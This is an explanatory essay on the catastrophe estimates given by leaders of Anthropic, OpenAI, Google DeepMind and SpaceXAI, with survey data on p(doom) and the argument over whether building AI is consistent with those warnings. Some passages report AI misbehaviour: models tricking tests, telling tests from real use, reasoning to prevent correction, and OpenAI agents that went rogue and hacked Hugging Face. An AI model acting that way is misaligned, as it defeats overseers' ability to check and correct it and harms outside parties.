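# AI Lab Leaders' Estimates of Catastrophe and the Case for Continuing to Build

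## The companies, the warnings and the question

Several heads of leading artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology they continue to develop could end in catastrophe, and some have put the chance between 10 and 25 percent. Whether a person can give such a warning and keep building without contradiction depends partly on facts, such as whether the technology would arrive anyway and whether careful companies make it safer. It also depends on ethics, because a catastrophe would affect billions of people who had no say in whether to take the risk.

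Some speakers use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction. Others mean that humanity permanently loses control of AI systems, or that AI causes enormous harm that most people would survive. A 10 percent chance of extinction is much grimmer than a 10 percent chance of a disaster most people survive, so it matters which one a speaker meant.

### The four companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Other firms, such as Meta, also train large models, but the warnings and conduct discussed here are mainly those of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

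Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on its dangers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the lack of easy answers left him with the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He had therefore put a version of outsiders' charge of inconsistency to himself before Anthropic existed.

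Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had long been its chief executive, became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring followed delays to models and a string of prominent departures. According to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Hassabis's own explanation was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, is "close at hand", and that leaving daily operations lets him concentrate on how it develops more broadly. When he talks about risk in late 2026, he therefore still has great influence over a frontier lab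 but no longer manages it day to day.

Elon Musk's AI company began as xAI, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk, who is SpaceX's chief executive, announced that he would rename it SpaceXSI. The company's standing among the four is less secure than Musk's fame would suggest. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he renamed his engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". SpaceX does sell compute, or computing power, by renting data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of the companies it is racing.

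### What the models can do, and what could go wrong

The nearest thing to an official account of AI's dangers is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, with advice from nominees from over 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students. They also found that AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own) could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models have gone well past these results since February 2026, but the results give an idea of how quickly AI has been improving.

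That slope might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The word has lately gained a second use in American politics. *Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (Sunil, 2026) reported that President Trump had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is where Musk's new initials come from. Trump's usage includes customer-service chatbots, which fall far short of what the word means in the debate about catastrophe.

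Much of the reason to expect trouble from a very clever machine lies in how developers make it. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. Alignment is the task of getting the resulting system to pursue the goals and keep within the limits its developers intend. This is difficult because a model can score well without doing what its developers intended. For example, if engineers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to trick the tests, and its score would be the same either way.

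Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes it harder to show that a model is safe, because good behavior in a test that the model recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Developers can usually notice and repair alignment failures in today's products. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues classify it under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, which understates its seriousness. The particular worry about superintelligence is that a system much more capable than its makers, with goals they did not intend, would have reason to prevent correction and might succeed.

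Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added extra safeguards to new models before releasing them, because their own testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would not remove this risk, because an obedient model is more dangerous than an unreliable one if its user wants to start an epidemic. According to Amodei, the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds in and how it tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

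The last term is recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Labs already do this to some degree, using their models to write code for later ones. People worry about a feedback loop in which each generation of models is better at AI research than the one before, so the next may arrive sooner and leave less time for safety work in between. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, and they gave AI that speeds up AI research as their example of how it might accelerate.

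### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

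Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were among them, each then chief executive of his lab. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the three first among the notable signatories, and the center had checked signatures by email or personal contact. Other leaders of their labs also appear on the signature list of the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed as well.

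Musk did not sign the statement, but a couple of months earlier he had signed an open letter that warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society" and asked for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of systems. He launched xAI the same year. Altman signed the statement, which warned of extinction but did not ask him to do anything in particular. He had criticized the earlier letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly has more detail, though it does drop the pause.

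Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was kept short because longer ones tend to bury the main message and people object to small details. Meyer had a less flattering explanation, that the sentence makes the technology sound powerful while avoiding any concrete step that might limit what the signatories do next. Both explanations can be true, because a statement with few demands will attract signatories who agree on little, and some of them will have liked it for that lack of demands. Others disliked the whole subject. The linguist Emily Bender wanted people to worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI.

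The Statement is therefore good evidence that in 2023 the heads of three frontier labs were willing to say, under their own names, that AI could cause human extinction and that this risk deserved the sort of attention nuclear war gets. But it contains no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could have signed it in good conscience, and so could someone who put it at 50 percent. It also contains no promise to slow down, so signatories who kept training models broke no commitment, though continuing may still have been odd. IT Brew observed at the time that the list of signatories read like a who's who of the corporate leaders developing the very thing they were cautioning against.

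### The apparent contradiction

That observation can be turned into a short argument:

1. These people think the technology may well cause a catastrophe.
2. They are building it as fast as their rivals.
3. So either they do not believe what they say, or they act wrongly by their own lights, or some further premise reconciles the two.

The first step relies more on the individual estimates than on the Statement. Its "may well" is deliberately loose, because how much a probability matters depends on the outcome. Even a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is an extraordinary thing to believe about one's own product.

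The second step needs qualifying, because the leaders do not all want to move equally fast. Amodei called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he disclosed a delay in training at his own company at the end of November. Musk's lab, if the story about the group chat is right, would like to be faster than it is. But all four companies are still building more capable models, and none of the four leaders has left the business. "As fast as their rivals" roughly describes how the companies behave, though it may not describe the pace each man would choose if he could set it for everyone.

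The first two steps don't contradict each other. They sound absurd together because most people assume, without noticing, that someone who thinks a technology may well cause a catastrophe should not help to build it. Anyone defending the leaders has to explain why this assumption, which looks like common sense, fails in their case.

A critic could accuse the four leaders of not believing their own warnings. The warnings may be a kind of advertising, or the leaders may believe them only in the way people believe they will die, agreeing that it is true but planning the week as if it were not. A critic could instead accuse them of believing the warnings fully and building anyway, out of ambition or for money. That would not be mysterious, because people do act against what they know, as doctors who smoke do. The answer may differ among the four. It may not be simple even for one of them, since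 a man can have a perfectly good argument for continuing and still hold it partly because he wants to continue.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei begins his reply by arguing that the size of the danger depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, so how to build it matters as well as whether to. He thinks it is fundamentally wrong to see building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, as he says some people do. His argument gives a builder something useful to do, but it doesn't yet explain why he in particular should be building, because staying out or trying to get everyone to stop is also a choice.

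A leader who found the missing premise would show that his actions are consistent with his beliefs, but not that he is justified in exposing the rest of the world to a danger he takes so seriously.

Defenders of the labs have mostly offered three candidates for that premise. According to the replaceability argument, someone else will build the technology anyway, so a lab that stayed out would prevent nothing. Anthropic in particular argues that a safety-focused company at the frontier lowers the risk, because it can study the most capable models and push its rivals toward better practices. Many people in the industry also argue that safety can only be learned by building, since developers have to find and fix faults in real systems while the faults are still small.

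## What each leader has said about the chance of catastrophe

How strong those three defenses need to be depends on how large a danger each leader believes in, and what kind. Amodei and Musk have given percentages, while Altman and Hassabis have avoided them. People in the industry call such a percentage a p(doom), meaning someone's personal probability that AI leads to catastrophe, but nobody has settled what counts as doom or by what year it would have to happen. Nearly all of the leaders' statements come from interviews and conference stages, where people speak loosely, and reporters have often made the loose wording worse.

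### Dario Amodei

At a Fortune conference in Utah on July 10, 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that "things will go really well", but with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong", as Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023).

He did not define "wrong" when he put the chance of things going wrong at 10 or 20 percent, but in the same session he sorted his worries by how soon they might arrive. In the near term, he worried about bias and misinformation. He thought that within a couple of years better models would let people do "very bad things" with science, engineering and biology. In the longer term, he worried about systems that act on their own and are hard to stop, and he put existential risk at "the extreme end of that". He advised the audience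 not to "freak out about" existential risk yet. Extinction was therefore only the most extreme of several dangers he described, and his estimate may cover the others too.

In an interview with the investor Logan Bartlett on October 6, 2023, Amodei put the "chance that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, a range that people still quote. The interview appeared as The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted the remark eleven days later.

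He gave no time span for that range, which he reached by adding up several dangers. A model might go wrong by itself. People, organizations or states might misuse one, or AI might set off conflict among them. Society might also fail to cope with AI. Some of these could kill everyone, but a war or a collapse of institutions could be a disaster for civilization and still leave most people alive.

Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate on September 17, 2025, at an Axios summit in Washington, where Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, asked him for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied "I really hate that term", then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75 percent.

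Those two numbers add up to 100, which leaves no room for anything in between. I doubt Amodei or anyone else believes AI must turn out either wonderful or terrible, so his answer looks like a rough simplification for a live audience. He didn't narrow down what he meant by "badly" in the rest of the conversation either. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job*, he also talked on stage about white-collar jobs disappearing within one to five years and about models that learn to cheat on their tests.

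His estimates of 10–20 percent, 10–25 percent and then 25 percent may not reflect a change of mind. The top of his range was already 25 percent in 2023, and Axios reported 25 percent as a number he had given before. He gave the 10–25 percent range in a long interview and the single figure on a stage, which may explain the difference.

His tone has darkened more clearly than his estimate has risen. In a January 2026 essay, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly and well. He called what was coming "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". A month later, on a podcast with the columnist Ross Douthat, he wondered whether the distance between the good ending and "some of the subtle bad endings" might be relatively small, according to the transcript, The New York Times'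 *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*. In September 2026 he said he agreed more than he disagreed with a researcher who had quit with a warning about AI, according to *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. He gave no new percentage on any of these occasions, and his November essay, which complains about people who treat the danger as a roll of dice, suggests that he has grown less fond of such numbers.

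Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a different estimate of between 0 and 10 percent in July 2025.

### How 25 percent became an extinction estimate

The most common mistake about these statements is to say that Amodei sees a one-in-four chance of human extinction. The conservative outlet The Blaze made it as early as October 2023, weeks after the Bartlett interview, in a headline about Google investing in a company whose chief "Admits AI Has a One in Four Chance of Destroying Humanity". Arnold (2023), in *Google Gets into a One in Four Chance to Destroy Humanity?*, reproduced the headline with some amusement. The Blaze presented the top of Amodei's range as his whole estimate and replaced a civilization-scale catastrophe with human extinction.

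Better-known outlets have repeated the second error. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column "What if they're right?" cited Amodei's 10 to 25 percent correctly but then concluded that AI's makers see a "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". When Axios reported his 2025 answer, it defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which made his 25 percent look like an estimate of that probability. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster", which is closer to what he had said in 2023 but still not what he said on stage. In August 2026, Royle quoted the phrase in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* and added in brackets that the future meant "our existence".

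Windows Central both understated and overstated Amodei's 25 percent estimate. Its headline understated the claim by applying the figure to job losses and security risks, while the article overstated it by referring to AI "dooming us all". Amodei gave no sign that the 2025 figure meant something different from the 2023 range. If the two mean roughly the same thing, ordinary unemployment is much less severe than the outcome he was describing.

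Amodei is partly to blame for listeners taking his number to mean "doom". VandeHei had asked him for a p(doom), so that interpretation was predictable, and Amodei objected to the term without offering another definition.

Judging by his words, Amodei counts extinction among the outcomes he is worried about, so his probability of extinction can't be higher than his probability of catastrophe and is presumably lower. His extinction figure would be 5 percent if extinction made up a fifth of the danger he has in mind, and close to 25 percent if it made up nearly all of it. He doesn't seem to have said publicly what share it makes up. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but that estimate isn't Amodei's.

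Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published that month, correctly gave his figure as a 10 to 25 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome". It also warned that people mean different things by "doom".

### Elon Musk

Musk was warning about AI before any of these companies except DeepMind existed. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and wanted regulators to oversee it. In September 2023 he told US senators there was "some chance – above zero" that AI "will kill us all". At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has collected many of the leaders' statements.

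He told the senators that the chance of AI going on to "kill us all" was "above zero", which describes a clear event but gives no specific number. In Saudi Arabia he gave a number for the chance that AI "goes bad", but that phrase could mean almost anything.

Another remark makes Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent harder to interpret. In late 2025, according to the institute's collection, he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". He found it hard to imagine people staying in charge of something vastly more intelligent than all of them together. For people who count the end of human control as doom, that is close to saying doom is certain. His percentage must therefore refer to something else, presumably AI that is in charge and treats us badly, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate from someone who fears the loss of control itself.

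Musk has also discussed the bad outcome with unusual calm for someone who thinks its probability might be as high as one in five. After releasing his Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Axios quoted the remark in its report on Amodei's summit appearance.

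He returned to the subject several times in 2026:

- In July The Economist asked him whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent risk of killer robots bringing down human civilization. He did not deny the danger, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), whose headline has him advising people to enjoy the journey and leave the stop button alone. Failing to deny a number is weaker than giving one, though several later headlines treat it as the same thing.
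- On September 9 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI destroying humanity, as TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported. Guénet, in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire* (2026), added that Cruz said it during a television appearance. This version names the worst event, and it is also second-hand.
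- At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that month, Musk answered a question about the growing alarm over AI with a joke. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* put it in its page title, which in English is roughly "we're all going to die anyway".
- Late in September he told the state broadcaster China Media Group that he saw about a 90 percent chance of a good outcome and 10 percent of a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

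The last of these is the most recent figure from any of the four men. It is at the bottom of Musk's usual range, but one interview that reached other countries through a news summary is weak evidence that he has become more hopeful, especially since Cruz quoted the full range two weeks earlier. Musk's estimate has hardly moved since 2024, but his attitude has changed. In 2014 he wanted governments to step in, and in 2023 he signed the letter asking for a pause, but by 2026 he was joking about the risk.

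### Sam Altman

In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The whole sentence is hard to read as anything but a dark joke, though people who quote only the first half make it sound like a forecast. Taken literally, "most likely" ought to mean more than 50 percent, which would be the highest estimate here. Altman wasn't simply joking about the subject, since he also published a blog post that year on why people should be afraid of machine intelligence.

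People misuse Altman's 2023 phrase "lights out for all of us" in a similar way. He was describing how bad the worst case would be, not how likely he thought it was. OpenAI took the same line that year in its post "Planning for AGI and Beyond", where Altman wrote that the company would proceed as if the risks were existential. He also asked the US Senate for federal licensing and outside audits of AI.

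By 2025 Altman sounded less alarmed. In his essay "The Gentle Singularity" he predicted that the arrival of much more intelligent machines would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. He told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute concluded that he appeared to have tempered his warnings, and I think that is right, although he was never consistently cheerful. That July he said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that "No one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*, 2025).

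In October 2025, Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, interviewed Altman for MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman said the chance of catastrophe was more than zero and big enough to take seriously, but he gave no figure. Later that month, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an AI deliberately taking over. Models could gradually shift what people believe without anyone having planned it, and many definitions of doom would not cover this.

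Altman sounded more worried again in September 2026. Some OpenAI agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and a new model was days from release. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina on September 2, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In the same interview, he said he didn't "want to go too doomer" and that things had so far gone better than people expected. On stage, he called his company "the pragmatic centrists", equally wary of "blind optimism" and "doomerism".

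He still gave no percentage, and he appears never to have given one. Lists of p(doom) figures usually list his as "more than zero", a view shared by nearly everyone who has considered the question. Without a figure, his critics can't accuse him of building something he gives a 25 percent chance of ending in disaster, but they can point out that he has described that disaster as the death of everybody and has declined to say how likely it is.

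### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has been more consistent than Altman but almost as vague. On a podcast in February 2024, he said the chance of catastrophe was not zero and was worth researching very carefully. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said he doesn't give a number because it would imply a precision that nobody has. He added that the risk was probably "non-negligible", which is slightly more informative than "non-zero", since a one-in-a-billion chance is also not zero.

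His reason is respectable but doesn't fully explain his silence, because someone who is very unsure can still give a very wide range, as one of his co-founders had already done.

Shane Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, was asked in a 2011 written questionnaire about AI risk for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology playing some part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. About the second he wrote: "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

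Legg's answer is by far the oldest one here, and in some ways the most careful. It specifies an event and a time span, and it is conditional, because the question was about AI that someone had built badly. Later users tend to omit that condition, and many lists print only "5–50%" as his p(doom). If Legg had thought there was a one-in-five chance of people building AI badly, and that only badly built AI would cause extinction, his overall probability would have been between 1 and 10 percent. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that supports a book arguing against building superintelligence, keeps the question but cuts the opening of his reply, including the part about eventual extinction.

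In the same questionnaire, Legg, who had already co-founded DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. His answer is fifteen years old and too dated to treat as his present view, but he doesn't seem to have given a newer number.

Hassabis's wording has changed little. In 2023 he wanted governments to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive". Speaking alongside Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he said that after human-level AI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

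Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and a signatory of the 2023 Statement, gave an answer close to his in August 2026. When Fortune asked how likely she thought human extinction from AI was, she told Royle, "It's not zero," and "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She was just as skeptical of confident predictions of abundance, such as Musk's claim that money won't matter by 2036. Her refusal to give a more precise estimate is more convincing because she applies the same standard to good news.

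Sundar Pichai, chief executive of the lab's parent company, Google, told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He reasoned that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. He therefore has two probabilities in mind, a high one if nobody responds and a lower one for what he actually expects, but he did not give a number for either.

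### The statements side by side

Only Legg's statement has a time span. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2035 would be an emergency for everyone now alive, while the same chance spread over several centuries would be a different sort of problem. Amodei and Musk have both talked as if very powerful AI is close, so it is reasonable to guess that their figures cover the next few decades at most.

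| Speaker | Date | Figure or wording | Event meant | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction, if AI is badly done | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Altman | 2015 | "probably, most likely" (a joke) | End of the world | None |
| Altman | 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | The worst case, with no probability | None |
| Amodei | July 2023 | 10–20% | AI "will go wrong" | None |
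| Musk | September 2023 | "above zero" | AI kills everyone | None |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None |
| Hassabis | February 2024 | Not zero | Catastrophe, undefined | None |
| Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Altman | October 2025 | More than zero | Catastrophe, undefined | None |
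| Ibrahim | August 2026 | "not zero" | Human extinction | None |
| Musk, according to Cruz | September 2026 | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | None |
| Musk | September 2026 | 10% | A bad outcome, undefined | None |

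## What such a number means and whether it is sincere

A weather forecaster who gives a 25 percent chance of rain in Boston tomorrow has named an event, a place and a day. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained about a quarter of the time. Nobody can check Amodei's 25 percent chance of catastrophe this way, because the catastrophe will happen once or not at all. Listeners therefore need to know exactly what he meant, and a percentage alone leaves out most of that.

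### What a percentage leaves out

A person's estimate can more than double depending on which event is being estimated. In a 2023 essay, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent. Either number could be listed as his p(doom).

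The time frame matters just as much. Someone who expects a steady 10 percent risk per decade should put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at more than 50 percent, because the risk accumulates over seven decades. The real risk is unlikely to be that steady, but "10 percent in the next ten years" can easily be a more pessimistic estimate than "25 percent this century".

A forecast also depends on what people do about the danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI risk specialists to estimate the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5 percent if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and 12 percent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

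When the head of a lab gives such a number, it may be unclear whether he assumes that his own company will carry on. Amodei has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. He could also believe that it would be 35 percent if Anthropic closed tomorrow, which would mean his company reduces the risk, or that it would be 20 percent, which would mean his company adds to it. His public figure fits both beliefs, but they have opposite implications for whether he should keep running the company.

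A number may be the speaker's own judgment or one adjusted for what other people think. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has given both kinds. In 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent", a remark that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. He explained that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower. When he takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows, he said, he gets something like 10 to 20 percent.

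Deferring a little to informed people who disagree is sensible, but it makes the public figures harder to combine. If Hinton lowers his number because of his colleagues, and they raise theirs because of him, the published estimates will agree more closely than their independent views do. A listener could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. Hinton doesn't claim much for his estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which TechSpot quoted him calling "just a wild guess". When a CBS interviewer asked him for a number in March 2023, he laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

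Two people can even agree about everything and still report 5 and 25 percent. Suppose they both believe the following:

- There is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050.
- If someone builds it, there is a 50 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it.
- If people lose control, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies.

People with the same beliefs can seem to disagree badly when they estimate the chance of "doom." Suppose three people each see a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 50 percent chance that humans permanently lose control if that happens, and a 20 percent chance that losing control leads to extinction. The first takes "doom" to mean permanent loss of control, so she multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and reports 25 percent. The second takes it to mean extinction, so he multiplies that result by 0.2 and reports 5 percent.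 The third also takes it to mean loss of control, but thinks the interviewer is asking what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and reports 50 percent.

### What surveys add

Surveys remove some of this confusion by putting the same question to many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different groups received different wordings of a question about extinction. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts took part between September and November 2025. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled the AI safety leaders who were due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. *Views on AI Existential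 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience at an event at Harvard University.

| Survey | Who answered | Event and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
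| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists from a panel of 272 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
| Summit poll | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
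| Harvard event | Audience members, before the event | Nearly the same as the first question above | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |

AI researchers' mean estimates are about two or three times the median estimates because a minority gave very high answers. The typical researcher in 2023 thought catastrophe unlikely, but quite a few thought it fairly likely.

Their answers are also logically inconsistent. The estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was higher than the estimate for extinction from AI by any route, which includes loss of control. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference between the groups suggests that a vivid description of how things go wrong makes the outcome seem more probable. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a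 millionfold, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Selection could also lower the estimates, because people who think AI research is dangerous may stay out of the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher numbers. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

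The figures from Saeri and colleagues look alarming partly because their threshold for catastrophe is low. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Forecasting tournaments that required far more deaths, 800 million in one case, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The study's 21.5 percent is therefore much less frightening than the same estimate for extinction would be.

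Each of the 272 researchers rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Axios nonetheless presented the 12 percent figure as the assessment of all 272. Some of the researchers had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than their peers, and may worry most about the risk they specialize in.

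Selection is strongest at the summit because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 probably won't make a career of preventing it, and the organizers won't invite him to a meeting of people who did. Respondents there still disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

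A result can depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and its median was about ten times as high. The gap of more than two years between the surveys, slightly different wording and the use of answer ranges may explain part of the difference, but people who spend an evening on AI and extinction are also an unusual group.

Amodei's 25 percent is ordinary among people who work on AI safety and high among AI researchers generally. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, one respondent in ten gave at least a 25 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Many people with nothing to sell have reached similar estimates, so he need not have invented his to get attention.

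### The charge that the warnings are marketing

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's chief adviser on AI, explains the warnings differently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. On this theory, frightened lawmakers pass rules that rich companies can afford to follow but startups can't.

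Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Amodei rejected the accusation a week later, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took his side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

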